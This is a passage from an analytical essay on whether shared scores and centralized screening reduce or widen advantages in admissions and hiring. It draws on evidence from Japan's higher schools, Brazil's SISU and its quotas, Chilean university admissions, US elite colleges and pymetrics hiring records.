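Some applicants try to deceive employers, for example by inventing experience or by adding material to a file to influence the software rather than inform a human reader. Virginia Backaitis's *The Candidate Might Not Be Who You Think* (2026) describes employers who wonder whether candidates are getting answers from AI during video interviews, or whether the person who turns up for work is the one they interviewed. Such tricks can be cheap, so they do not necessarily favor the rich. A trick that gets past a shared screen can work at every employer that uses it,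 until the vendor fixes the fault for all of them.

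## Advantages already inside the score

Coaching and writing tools improve an application in the months before an institution judges it. Parents and schools prepare the applicant for many years before that, and much of that preparation makes the applicant more suitable. In the cutoff model, this raises v, and an accurate shared score fully reflects the increase.

A uniform score can therefore close the gap between equally suitable applicants with different resources and still widen the overall gap. In the invented example of 200 applicants, this happened because the shared score was more accurate than the separate ones. It can also happen when a uniform system lets the highest scorers compete for places that distance, fees or rules had kept out of their reach. In both Japan and Brazil, introducing central assignment based on a national exam shifted places toward applicants from better-off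 areas or families.

### Japan's eight higher schools

In the early twentieth century, graduates of Japan's national higher schools could enter the Imperial Universities automatically. By 1908 there were eight of these schools. School 1, in Tokyo, was the most prestigious, and most of the others were in provincial cities such as Sendai, Kanazawa and Kagoshima.

In most years each school chose its own students, and an applicant could apply to only one school. In three periods the government placed applicants centrally instead. The exam and the placement method changed at different times, which helps separate their effects.

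| Period | Entrance exam | Who placed applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Separate | Each school |
| 1901 | Shared | Each school |
| 1902–1907 | Shared | Government |
| From 1908 | Shared | Each school |
| 1917–1918 | Shared | Government |
| From 1919 | Shared | Each school |
| 1926–1927 | Shared | Government, with at most two choices |
| From 1928 | Separate | Each school |

Under central assignment, the government first ranked all applicants nationwide by exam score and selected as many top scorers as there were places across all schools. It then assigned them to schools in order of score by the Boston mechanism, in which schools fill up with first choices before they consider second ones. An applicant who ranked schools badly could still miss out on a place at a better school, but nobody below the national cutoff could get in by ranking an unpopular school first.

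Applicants responded by aiming higher. Under the old rule, someone who tried for School 1 and failed had no place that year. Central assignment let the same person list School 1 first and a provincial school as a backup. When central assignment returned in 1917, applicants in every region became more likely to put School 1 first. School 1 rejected most of them, and the rejected applicants with high scores took places at provincial schools.

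| Entrants | Average per year when schools chose | Change under central assignment |
|---|---|---|
| School 1, from Tokyo | 105 | −27 |
| School 7, from its own prefecture | 96 | −48 |
| School 6, from Tokyo | 9 | +12 |
| School 8, from Tokyo | 20 | +20 |
| All schools, from Tokyo | 201 | +25 (12%) |
| All schools, from each prefecture within 100 km of Tokyo | 26 | +12 (45%) |

These estimates compare each prefecture with itself over time and adjust for changes in its number of middle-school graduates. The 12% rise for Tokyo could be chance variation between years, but the 45% rise for the surrounding prefectures is much more certain. Tokyo's rise may have been smaller because many of its best applicants were already getting in, while more of those from nearby prefectures were close to the admission cutoff.

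Most western and northern prefectures lost places. The school principals fought the system partly for this reason. They complained that provincial schools lost their best local students to Tokyo and received students who had wanted to go elsewhere. Rural communities had given land and money to build the schools, and more of their own applicants were now failing to get into any of them. The education ministry wanted the best students in the country, wherever they came from. The two sides bargained over the policy every year, which is why it changed so often.

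### Why the Tokyo area gained

Two things favored applicants from around Tokyo. The area was richer and had more middle schools, so it produced more high scorers. Its local school, School 1, was also the hardest to enter. Under the old rule, many strong applicants from the area used their only application on School 1 and were not admitted anywhere, although their scores would have qualified them for a provincial school.

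An invented example shows how these two things combine. A city school and a rural school have 90 places each, and 200 people apply from each area. Among them, 120 city applicants and 60 rural applicants are strong, and the exam identifies them correctly. When applicants can apply to only one school, everyone chooses the local one.

| Applicants | Number | Places, one application each | Places, central assignment |
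|---|---|---|---|
| City, strong | 120 | 90 (75%) | 120 (100%) |
| City, weaker | 80 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Rural, strong | 60 | 60 (100%) | 60 (100%) |
| Rural, weaker | 140 | 30 (21%) | 0 (0%) |
| All city | 200 | 90 | 120 |
| All rural | 200 | 90 | 60 |

Under the old rule, the city and the rural area get the same number of places, but a strong city applicant is 25 percentage points less likely to get one than an equally strong rural applicant. Central assignment treats equal scores equally, which removes the advantage the old rule gave to poorly resourced rural applicants and creates an overall gap of 30 points in favor of the city.

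The Japanese reforms provide limited evidence about shared scores because the schools already used a shared exam in most of the years when they chose their own students. The comparison is therefore mainly between two ways of placing people with the same kind of score in schools. In 1901, the government introduced the shared exam and let applicants take it at any school, but schools still chose their own students. Neither the share applying to School 1 nor the distance students moved changed much. This is only one year's change, but it suggests that central assignment, not the exam, moved places toward Tokyo.

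The old system also allowed each person only one application. Applicants therefore could not gain by sending many, which is the advantage that Peng and Garg expect a shared score to remove. Central assignment gave every applicant something like the ability to apply everywhere, and it most helped those whose scores were good enough for some school but not for their first choice.

### Four decades later

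The effects of the reforms were still visible in 1939, when a Japanese directory of notable people listed 55,742 executives, politicians, scholars and others. Among people who turned 17 during the first period of central assignment, the number of notable people born in the Tokyo area, relative to the rest of the country, was 13% higher than in the cohorts before and after them. For the top 0.05% of earners, the increase was 21%. Most of the Tokyo-born students who went to provincial schools moved back, so the provinces did not gain their skills either.

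The country may have benefited overall. Cohorts that entered higher education under central assignment produced 15–17% more top-ranking civil officials than other cohorts, after allowing for trends over time. The rise among the schools' graduates was much larger than the fall among other officials, which suggests that the schools did more than attract people who would have risen to the top anyway. The strongest students seem to have gained more from the demanding education. However, a government has a limited number of top posts, so some of these officials must have won promotions that would otherwise have gone to people from neighboring cohorts.

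### Brazil's national exam

Brazil's reform is closer to the change that Hedden and Raghavan have in mind, because Brazilian universities previously judged applicants separately. The country's public universities charge no tuition and are usually the most selective in their states. Before 2010, each ran its own entrance exam. Students could apply to as many as they liked, but each application required another fee and another exam, often in another city and sometimes on the same day as another university's exam. Students who could afford the fees and travel could apply to more universities.

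In January 2010 the education ministry opened SISU, an online platform that fills places at participating public universities using results from the national exam, ENEM. One exam fee of about $20, which many students do not have to pay, now covers every university on the platform. Students know their results before they apply, and they have several days to choose up to two programs, each a particular degree at a particular university. The platform publishes provisional cutoffs every day, and students can change their choices until it closes. SISU then places them by deferred acceptance. Programs can weight the parts of the exam differently, so a student's score varies a little from one program to another.

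Every SISU applicant thus knows their own score and can see roughly where it is good enough, which is much of what only well-informed applicants knew in the earlier example with two colleges. The limit of two choices matters less when students can keep revising them, but someone who checks the cutoffs every evening still has an advantage over someone who applies once and doesn't check again.

Universities joined at different times, 59 of them in the first year. *Centralized Admission and the Student-College Match* (Machado and Szerman, 2016) uses this staggered timing to compare the same programs before and after they joined, accounting for nationwide changes and trends within each state. After a program joined, its new students had ENEM scores about a third of a standard deviation higher. The share from another state rose by 2.5 percentage points, a relative increase of about a quarter.

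The rise in scores probably overstates how much better the students were. Programs that join SISU start selecting students by their ENEM scores, so their entrants' scores would rise even if ENEM were no better than the universities' own exams at finding suitable students. The students who lost out may have been those who did well on the universities' old exams.

Most student characteristics changed little in this first analysis. A later paper, *Centralized college admissions and student composition* (Machado and Szerman, 2021), found that centralization reduced the share of women and raised students' average age. It also found suggestive evidence that centralization widened the difference in quality between stronger and weaker institutions. This would make sense if the highest scorers across the country began to gather at the same few institutions.

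### Who lost places to SISU

The effect on poorer students matters most for the claim about advantage. Mello (2022), in *Centralized Admissions, Affirmative Action, and Access of Low-Income Students to Higher Education*, found that SISU changed where better-off students enrolled and that these students crowded out poorer ones, especially from the least competitive degrees. As in Japan, high scorers who missed their first choice could now easily take a less popular place that would once have gone to a local student.

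Mello measured this mainly by the share of new students who had spent all three years of high school in the public system, a common sign of lower income in Brazil, where richer families often pay for private schools. In the online appendix, Mello estimated that moving a program to SISU lowered this share by about 3.8 percentage points when the number of places reserved for disadvantaged students was average.

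In Peng and Garg's model, a shared score shifts places from people who apply widely to people who do not. If richer Brazilians had been sitting more entrance exams, the model would predict the opposite of what Mello found. But SISU also made it cheap to apply to a university a thousand kilometers away, in addition to replacing many scores with one. Public universities are free, but students still have to pay for rent and food, so those who can afford to live away from home gain more from this change than those who have to stay. The cheaper applications may have helped richer students more than the shared score hurt them.

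Mello's figure also describes who enrolls, so it is relevant to the overall gap. Rich and poor students of the same ability may have had more equal chances under SISU than before, while fewer poor students enrolled. Finding out would require following equally able students under both systems.

### Equal scores, unequal students

Feinmann and Hsu Rocha (2025) come closer to separating the two gaps in *Social Mobility and Higher Education*. They followed Brazilians who finished high school and took ENEM between 2009 and 2014. They could not link students to their parents' incomes, so they ranked students by the average income of the area around their high school.

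Students who ranked ten percentiles higher by income were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to attend a public college. Among students with the same math score, the difference was practically zero. Feinmann and Hsu Rocha conclude that public admissions are income-neutral once scores are equal, and that results before college are the main barrier for poorer students.

Fewer than 3% of students in the poorest 40% scored well enough to get into the average program at an elite public college, meaning one in the top 5% nationally by graduates' earnings.

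| Public colleges, ranked by graduates' earnings | Students from the poorest fifth | Students from the richest fifth | Average ENEM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 40% of all colleges | 22% | 21% | 531 |
| 41st–70th percentile | 17% | 27% | 559 |
| 71st–90th percentile | 15% | 35% | 589 |
| 91st–95th percentile | 6% | 49% | 646 |
| Top 5% | 3% | 62% | 683 |

A moderate difference in average scores is enough to produce a steep pattern like this, even if every applicant is scored the same way. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and the well-resourced group's average is half a standard deviation higher. If there are places for half of all applicants, about 60% of the well-resourced and 40% of the poorly resourced get in. With places for only 5%, 7.4% and 2.6% get in, so a well-resourced applicant is almost three times as likely to succeed.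 With places for 1%, as at the most selective colleges, the ratio is about four to one, and well-resourced applicants take about 80% of the places.

The finding of neutrality has limits. Neighborhood income does not capture differences between families in the same neighborhood, and students with equal math scores may have different scores in other subjects. Many universities also reserved places for disadvantaged students in these years, which may partly explain the neutrality by offsetting an advantage that richer students would otherwise have had. And if exam coaching raised richer students' scores, a poorer student with the same score may be more suitable. Treating equal scores equally would then still favor richer students over equally suitable poorer ones.

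Rich students who narrowly miss a place at a free public university can also pay for one somewhere else. A student who ranked ten percentiles higher by income was about 2.4 percentage points more likely to attend a private college, and this difference barely shrank among students with the same math score. Public spending still favors rich students, because they fill the public colleges that receive the most money per student. Feinmann and Hsu Rocha calculate that the richest tenth of students receive 6.75 times as much public money for higher education as the poorest tenth.

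### Reserved places

Brazil dealt with the difference in scores by keeping the exam and changing the cutoffs. A 2012 law required federal institutions to reserve half the places in every program for students from public high schools, with smaller quotas within that half for low-income and nonwhite students. Institutions had until 2016 to comply fully. Each program now has separate cutoffs for reserved and open places. Barahona, Dobbin and Otero (2023), in *Affirmative Action in Centralized College Admissions Systems*, simulated this rule in the state of Minas Gerais and found that cutoffs for reserved places were 35 points lower on average, almost half a standard deviation.

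A public-school student whose score lies between the two cutoffs gets in, while a private-school student with the same score does not. The law creates this gap in admission between students with equal scores to narrow the overall gap between the two groups. It may also create a gap between equally suitable students, depending on how well the score measures suitability in each group. People with different views of equality of opportunity will disagree about which gap matters more.

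Barahona and colleagues report that the law increased public-school students' share of admissions to the most selective tenth of federal programs by 55%. The share going to nonwhite public-school students rose by 95%.

The effect on the poorest students was smaller. Feinmann and Hsu Rocha estimate that reserving another 10% of a program's places raised the share of its students from the poorest fifth by 0.9 percentage points and lowered the share from the richest fifth by 1.2 points. At that rate, raising the reserved share from zero to half would add only about 4.5 points for the poorest fifth. More than four in five Brazilian high school students attend public schools, and many of them are not poor, so most reserved places can go to students outside the poorest fifth.

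A rule based on school type also gives families a new reason to plan ahead. Mello (2021), in *Affirmative Action and the Choice of Schools*, found that the quotas led more students to move from private to public schools, especially from private schools with poor results. Families leaving those schools gave up little and gained access to the reserved places.

Reserved places also limited the harm that SISU did to poorer students. In Mello's estimates, programs that reserved more places lost fewer public-school students after joining SISU. High scorers from private schools could still apply from across the country, but they could compete only for the unreserved places.

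### What the reserved places cost

Barahona and colleagues compared students just above and just below each cutoff to test the common criticism that quotas put students on courses they cannot cope with. Public-school students who barely won a reserved place were more likely to be in college four years later, and in a better program, than those who barely missed one. Private-school students who barely missed an open place lost little, largely because they could afford good private colleges.

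To estimate the effect on everyone, Barahona and colleagues needed differences in scores that were unrelated to ability. They used the luck involved in the exam, since some students happen to get stricter essay graders or harder versions of the multiple-choice test. A student near the lucky end of this range scores about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than one near the unlucky end. Unlike coaching, this luck doesn't depend on a student's background, but it counts at every university on the platform.

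Their model projects that reserving half of the places raises the lifetime earnings of the average public-school student by 1.02%, lowers those of the average private-school student by 1.34%, and hardly changes total earnings. The projections are based on the students' progress in college because it was too early to observe their earnings.

Quotas can also change the scores and qualifications students compete with. *Shifting Pathways* (Mello, Melo and Santos, 2026) compares areas where the law added many reserved places with areas where it added few. Among students who could use the places, high school completion rose by 2.7% and participation in ENEM by 5.1%. Some had apparently seen no point in finishing school or taking the exam while the best universities were out of reach. The cutoff model treats v as fixed, so it does not include this gain in v for the poorly resourced group.

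Students who could not use the places became 7.3% less likely to enroll at a federal university and 5.8% more likely to enroll at a private college. Mello and colleagues also found that these students became 4% more likely to graduate on time, mainly because more of them finished degrees at private colleges. Competition for public places remains intense. In January 2026, SISU received 1.8 million applications for 274,000 places.

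### What American colleges add to the score

Brazil's public universities ignore essays, activities and letters of recommendation. Highly selective private colleges in the United States consider all three, so their admissions show how looking beyond a score affects the advantages of rich applicants.

Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, combined admissions records with tax data for the eight Ivy League colleges, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. Children from the richest 1% of families were more than twice as likely to attend one of these colleges as middle-class children with the same SAT or ACT score. About two thirds of the difference arose because the colleges were more likely to admit the richer applicants. The rest came from differences in who applied and who accepted an offer.

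Preferences for legacies, the children of alumni, explained a little under half of the admissions advantage. Legacy applicants from the richest 1% were about five times as likely to get in as other applicants with similar scores and ratings. They had no such edge at top colleges their parents had not attended, so it did not come from a talent that test scores fail to measure. In the cutoff model, legacy status lowers the cutoff P_f for certain applicants at a single college. Sharing a score would leave this advantage in place unless colleges also agreed to use only that score.

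Athletic recruitment explained about a quarter of the advantage. Roughly one in eight admitted students from the richest 1% of families was a recruited athlete, compared with one in twenty from the poorest 60%. The rest came from the ratings that admissions officers give for activities, leadership and character. Rich applicants got higher nonacademic ratings, but not higher academic ratings, than others with the same test scores. Many of those with high nonacademic ratings had attended private high schools, which can offer more activities and write more detailed recommendations.

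These advantages could be justified if the people who have them do especially well later. Chetty, Deming and Friedman found that legacy status, athletic recruitment and high nonacademic ratings did not predict higher earnings, attendance at an elite graduate school or a job at a prestigious firm, whereas test scores did. By these measures, the admissions advantage of rich applicants did not reflect greater suitability, though a college may have other reasons to want athletes or good leaders.

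The leading public universities in the same study gave rich applicants no advantage over others with equal scores, much like public universities in Brazil. This suggests that private colleges' broader judgment is worse for poorer applicants than a score is, and colleges rely on that judgment even more when an applicant withholds a test score. But broader judgment does not have to favor the rich, since a college can use it to judge scores in the context of the applicant's school, as Dartmouth does.

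Chetty, Deming and Friedman estimate that ending all three advantages would raise the share of students from outside the richest 5% of families by about 9 percentage points. That is a large change for these colleges, but it would not change the differences in scores. American children from the richest 1% of families are 13 times as likely as those from the poorest fifth to score 1300 or higher on the SAT or the equivalent on the ACT. A college that admitted students by score alone would reject many rich applicants who now get in through family ties or sport, but it would give many of their places to other applicants from well-off families.

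## Repeated rejection and routes around the shared screen

Central assignment in Japan and Brazil ranked applicants by a national exam. Hiring software seldom ranks all applicants by a single measure, because employers that buy from the same vendor usually get different models. Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics records of 4,197,168 applications, which 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. These records show how much an applicant can still gain from a second or a tenth application when employers share a vendor but usually use different models.

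### What pymetrics' clients have in common

The games measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. Applicants score well with a client's model if they play more like the client's current employees than like random people in pymetrics' database.

Bommasani and colleagues found that 142 pairs of employers shared one of the 42 models serving more than one company, but few people applied to two employers with the same model. Far more often, different models scored the same stored game results. Someone who played badly because of a headache would carry those results into every application to a pymetrics client for most of a year. In the cutoff model, the error therefore has one part common to all pymetrics clients and another that varies between screening models.

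### No recommendation anywhere

Bommasani and colleagues counted people as systemically rejected if pymetrics recommended them for none of the positions they applied to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten.

To judge whether these rates are high, Bommasani and colleagues compared them with the rates expected if positions rejected applicants independently. For someone who applied to four positions, this baseline is the chance that four randomly chosen applicants, one for each position, would all be rejected. If every position rejected 42% of applicants, the pymetrics average, that chance would be about 3%. For ten positions, it would be about 0.02%. The researchers calculated the baseline from each position's own rejection rate and found more systemic rejection than it predicts, however many applications people had sent.

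The figure for ten applications is based on very few people. About 84% of applicants applied to only one pymetrics position, and 522 applied to exactly ten, so 4% of them is about 20 people. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. Some of these companies probably used screening software, but not all from one vendor. Across all numbers of applications, the baseline's predictions differed from the actual results by no more than chance would produce. For example, it predicted that 33% of applicants with four applications would hear back from nobody, and the actual figure was 29%. Bommasani and colleagues take the contrast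 as a sign that the extra rejection in pymetrics' data may be distinctive of centralized screening.

### Shared errors or real differences

The contrast is weaker than it looks because applicants differ in suitability. Suppose half of all applicants have an 80% chance of passing any screen and the other half have a 30% chance. Suppose also that the screens' errors are independent, which makes this market a polyculture by the definition used in the simplest models. About 12% of people who apply four times will then fail everywhere, compared with 4% under the baseline, which uses only the overall pass rate of 55%. The excess comes entirely from the weaker applicants.

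The fictitious applicants could not differ in this way, because the experiment's designers made the résumés equally appealing apart from traits such as race, gender and age. The same résumé also rarely went to more than one position, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat résumés as belonging to one person if they matched on name and on the traits the experiment tested. This method would probably miss cases where several employers disliked the same detail of someone's work history. Employers' decisions were therefore likely to look independent whether or not employers make the same errors about real people.

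Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that having no outside measure of applicants' quality limits what they can conclude about repeated rejection. But one of their results counts against the simplest explanation, that some people are unsuitable for everything. When they had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 of them.

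The choice of baseline matters in other settings too. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, compared 72 language models' answers to the same 14,042 exam questions. The models agreed far more than expected under a baseline that accounted only for each model's overall accuracy. When the baseline also accounted for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. In hiring, an applicant's suitability plays the same role as a question's difficulty.

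Adjusting for how difficult each case is can also hide a real monoculture. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, a type of prediction program, to predict people's incomes from census data. When they compared these programs only with one another, the errors looked independent, because any case that all 40 got wrong was counted as a hard one. The similarity appeared only after they added other types of program. Likewise, a researcher who estimated suitability from pymetrics' own scores would classify suitable people as unsuitable if every model underrated them. Distinguishing shared error from real unsuitability would take a measure from outside the system, such as the job performance of people hired despite low scores.

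The reuse of game results makes some shared error almost certain, but nobody knows how much of the repeated rejection it explains.

### Twenty-five applications instead of ten

The result most directly relevant to the claim about advantage comes from a simulation. The records only include outcomes for positions people chose to apply to. But a pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same gameplay, so Bommasani and colleagues could simulate how 939 randomly chosen applicants would have fared at positions they never applied to.

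For each person, Bommasani and colleagues listed as plausible alternatives every model that had screened at least one applicant in common with the models that person had faced. The lists averaged 145 models, whereas applicants had faced an average of 1.23. The researchers then drew models at random from each list and measured the share of people who got no recommendation. That share first fell below 0.1% when each person applied to 25 models, compared with ten under the baseline that assumes the models' decisions are independent.

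The exact number depends on a few people, because 0.1% of 939 is less than one person. It is also an average, so the risk is higher for some applicants. Someone recommended by only 52 of the 495 models has about a 6% chance of being rejected by all of 25 randomly chosen models.

Even so, the simulation suggests that applying widely keeps its value when employers share a vendor but not a model. This does not contradict Peng and Garg's theorem, which assumes that every employer gives an applicant the same score and that places are limited. Pymetrics instead recommends everyone who scores above 0.5, however many people that is.

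The table shows what a fixed threshold does. All applicants are equally suitable, each screen passes 58% of them, and errors are normally distributed.

| Applications | Rejected everywhere, independent errors | Rejected everywhere, half of error variance shared | Rejected everywhere, one shared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 6% | 42% |
| 25 | Almost 0% | 2% | 42% |

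When screening errors are partly shared, extra applications keep helping for longer than when errors are independent. Someone who sends 25 applications then has a 12-point advantage over someone who sends four. With independent errors the advantage is only 3 points, because four chances are already enough for almost everyone. Partial sharing also makes going from one application to four less helpful, so it narrows the gap between people who apply once and people who apply a few times, but it can widen the gap between people who apply a few times and people who apply very often.

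This widening depends on the screens being easy to pass. If each screen passed only 5% of applicants, going from 10 applications to 25 would cut the chance of failing everywhere by about 32 points with independent errors, but by only about 12 with partly shared ones. Getting a job is more like passing one of these harder screens. For an average pymetrics position, the software would have recommended about 1,400 people, and the employer still had to choose among them. At that stage, one person can take a place from somebody else by sending an extra application, as in Peng and Garg's model. In the earlier example with limited places, sharing half of the error variance removed only about a third of the advantage of applying ten times.

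These results do not show that richer applicants gain more from applying widely. The records do not include applicants' income, schooling or family background, so they do not show whether people who sent ten applications had more resources than those who sent one. Reusing game results also makes later applications take less effort, since applicants do not have to replay the common games for each new employer.

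### Racial disparities that differ by position

The records include self-reported race for about 40% of applicants. American regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a hiring procedure deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Pymetrics passes when all positions are combined. It recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

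However, the regulators' guidance applies to each job separately, and the total hides large differences between jobs. After correcting for the number of positions tested, Bommasani and colleagues found that 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. Popular positions were more likely to fail, and the positions that failed for Black applicants received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the screening had recommended every group at the highest group's rate for the failing positions, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

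The test does not compare equally suitable people, so its results are closer to an overall gap than to a gap at equal suitability. Race is also not a measure of resources. But the findings show that applicants do not all have the same odds everywhere, even when employers share a vendor. For Black applicants, the average ratio was 0.94 in sales jobs and 0.65 in architecture and engineering, though the second figure covers only eight positions. Applicants' chances depended on which employer's model scored their games, and they had no way of finding that out.

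In an interview published as *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, suggested that some ways of playing the games may be proxies for race, and that clients' existing workforces may not be very diverse. She also mentioned a game that uses balloons to measure risk tolerance. Caution may mean something different in a person close to poverty than in someone who has never missed a meal. If that is right, every employer whose model rewards risk-taking would underrate the same poor applicants, and sending more applications would do little to help them. Researchers cannot test this idea with the pymetrics data.

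### Referrals

Bana told Smith that job seekers should apply across different roles and industries, because sending more applications through identical screening only repeats the same evaluation. Bana also recommended asking acquaintances for help, since a referral can sometimes bypass the software.

A way around the screen helps an applicant more when employers share the screen. Suppose ten employers each pass 58% of applicants, and a referral gets an application read by a manager at one more employer, who independently says yes 30% of the time. If the ten employers use separate screens with independent errors, an applicant is almost certain to pass at least one, and the referral adds almost nothing. If they all use the same screen, 42% of applicants fail everywhere, and the referral reduces that to about 29%. If only well-resourced applicants had such referrals, sharing the screen would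 create a gap of about 13 points in the chance of being rejected everywhere between equally suitable people, where there had been almost none. Castera and colleagues gave a similar warning, based on their model, about markets where institutions share a score for one group but not for another.

How far this happens depends on who can get a referral and how often employers let a referral replace the screen. The pymetrics data don't measure either. Pymetrics screened for both banking and warehouse jobs, and a warehouse worker may know someone at another warehouse just as a banker's child may know someone at a bank. Referrals to the best-paid jobs plausibly go mostly to people from well-off families, but these data can't confirm that.

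### University places outside the platform in Chile

Chilean university admissions provide better evidence about who gets around a central system. Chile's 25 traditional universities have long filled their places through a central platform, which uses deferred acceptance and ranks applicants by national exam results and school grades. Until 2012, eight large private universities stayed outside the platform. They generally asked for the same exam results, but students applied to them directly. Most of their offers became final after the platform announced its assignments, so a student could give up a place from the platform for one of these offers.

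Kapor, Karnani and Neilson (2022), in *Aftermarket Frictions and the Cost of Off-Platform Options in Centralized Assignment Mechanisms*, estimated who could get these places. Enrollment alone doesn't show this, because a student who does not enroll at a private university may have had no offer or may not have wanted one. When the eight universities joined the platform in 2012, students began to rank them alongside the others, which revealed how much different kinds of students liked them. Kapor and colleagues used these preferences to estimate how many qualified students would have enrolled in 2010 and 2011 if all of them had received an offer, and compared this with the number who did enroll.

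The paper divides students by sex and by whether they had attended a private high school without state subsidies, as about a tenth of exam takers had. The table gives the chance, implied by its main estimates, that an off-platform program was open to students from another region who scored above the program's cutoff.

| Students with scores above the cutoff | Chance that the place was open to them |
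|---|---|
| Men from private schools | 60% |
| Women from private schools | 57% |
| Men from public or subsidized schools | 33% |
| Women from public or subsidized schools | 23% |

The paper's text gives the first figure as 70% and the last as 22%, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is large either way. It also approximates the gap between equally suitable students, because all the students compared had scored well enough. The cause is unclear from the estimates. Universities may have favored private-school applicants, or public-school students may not have known that they could apply directly. Difficulty paying fees is a less likely explanation, because the model accounts for price, and students could use government loans and scholarships at all of these universities.

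Off-platform offers also affected students who never wanted one. When someone gave up a place offered through the platform, the program had to fill it from a waitlist, usually by telephone. Staff sometimes called three people for each vacancy, and anyone who missed the call could lose the chance. One admissions officer told Kapor and colleagues that, in extreme cases, programs had admitted low-ranked students who begged for a place. On average, programs ended up with 12% fewer students than they wanted.

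Informal routes around the central assignment do not necessarily favor wealthy or well-connected applicants. In the waitlist estimates, when a place at a traditional university opened up for waitlisted students from another region, it reached about 20% of qualified women from public schools but only about 6% of qualified men from private schools.

After the eight universities joined, 80% of students with a place at a traditional university enrolled at one, up from 74%. First-year dropout from these universities fell most among women from public schools, by 2.7 percentage points, but graduation within seven years rose most among men from private schools, by 3.7 points. These are comparisons between one year's students and the next, so other changes may have contributed. Kapor and colleagues also used their model to estimate how much students valued the change, and found that poorer students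 gained more than richer ones.

A central system can also let applicants appeal its first decision. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) points out that appeals, unlike Chile's off-platform offers, follow formal standards of review, and that families who expect to appeal rank schools with this in mind. A parent who knows how appeals work therefore has an advantage before the assignment is made.

### Employers who skip the top scorers

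Applicants seek out referrals and off-platform places, but employers can also depart from a shared ranking to avoid competing with rivals for the same top scorers. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026) worked out how employers should do this.

In the model, every firm sees the same score for each applicant, and the score is the probability that the applicant passes an interview. Each firm wants to hire as many people as possible but can interview only a limited share of the pool. It makes an offer to everyone who passes, and an applicant with several offers picks one at random. If n firms interview someone with score s, and that person either passes everywhere or fails everywhere, each firm has an s/n chance of hiring them.

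Suppose two firms can each interview 20% of applicants, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both interview the top fifth, they compete for the same people and together hire 18% of all applicants. But a firm can expect at most half a hire from an applicant it shares with its rival, and 0.6 of a hire from an applicant with a score of 0.6 whom only it interviews. In equilibrium, each applicant above 0.6 therefore gets an interview at exactly one firm, and the two firms together hire 32% of all applicants. The additional jobs go to people with scores between 0.6 and 0.8, whom neither firm interviews when both choose the top fifth.

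When there are many firms, each able to interview a fifth of the pool, this behavior multiplies the number of hires by about 2.8 if each applicant would get the same interview result at every firm, and by five if results are independent across firms. Differences in firms' popularity with applicants also help. If interview results are the same everywhere, the less popular firms do best by interviewing only people whom the popular firms have passed over.

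Strategic employers thus reduce the exclusion that a shared score can cause, but they also restore some of the advantage of applying widely. Baek and colleagues assume that everyone applies to every firm. Suppose instead that some people can apply to only one of the two firms in the example. If both firms interview the top fifth, someone with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of a job with one application or two. Now suppose the firms divide the applicants between them, and either firm is equally likely to be the one that interviews people with a given score. The same person still has a 90% chance with two applications but only 45% with one, because half the time the single application goes to the firm that doesn't interview people with that score. If that person knew which firm did, one application would be enough for a 90% chance.

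Employers may not be able to behave this way. To choose well, a firm has to know how many rivals are interviewing the same people, and it can learn this only slowly from its own records. Baek and colleagues calculate how many interviews a firm would need to tell a group of applicants in which 10% of interviews lead to a hire from one in which 15% do. It would need 80 from each group to be right 80% of the time and 254 to be right 95% of the time, and its rivals would have to keep interviewing the same way while it learned. They conclude that the platform supplying the scores would have to tell employers how much competition there is for each applicant. They expect firms without that information to keep interviewing the same top scorers.

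Baek and colleagues' results are theoretical, and they have no data on how real employers behave. Their model also doesn't specify how firms divide the applicants. They note that, among people with a score of 0.6, one firm might choose graduates of one college while its rival chooses graduates of another. This avoids competition as well as any other division would, and the same number of people get jobs. But if employers interview people below the top scorers only when they graduated from expensive colleges, the additional interviews will go mainly to applicants from well-off families, even though every employer started with the same scores.

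## Other ways to remove the same advantages

Referrals, places filled outside the platform and employers who skip the top scorers can all bring back advantages that a shared score removes. Several other reforms target the same advantages, and most let each institution keep judging applicants in its own way. If one of these reforms works equally well, the fairness case for a shared score is weaker.

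| Reform | Advantage it targets | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on applications | Sending more applications | Choosing well matters more | Models |
| Counting each person once | Having several entries in a lottery | Checking identities | US visa figures before and after |
| Fee waivers and common forms | Being able to afford more applications | Lost fees, more files to read | Studies of American colleges |
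| Lottery near the cutoff | Scoring a few points higher | Some accuracy | Simulations |
| Average of many evaluations | Sending more applications | Every institution must assess everyone | Simulations |

### Limiting the number of applications

Students apply to British universities through a shared service, UCAS, which lets them choose up to five courses. No more than four can be in medicine, and a student cannot apply to both Oxford and Cambridge in the same year. One fee covers all five choices, and each university still makes its own decisions.

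A limit removes the advantage of applying widely only if everyone reaches it. In the earlier example with separate scores, people who applied ten times led those who applied once by 67 points. A limit of five would still leave a gap of 51 points, and a limit of two would leave 24. The flat fee therefore matters as much as the limit, because students who have paid it can use all five choices at no extra charge.

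A low limit also makes knowing where to apply more important, as New York's old limit of five high school programs did. Strong students have to guess whether Oxford or Cambridge is more likely to accept them, and a school that sends many students to both can help them guess. Students without a place get another chance through Clearing, which fills the remaining vacancies.

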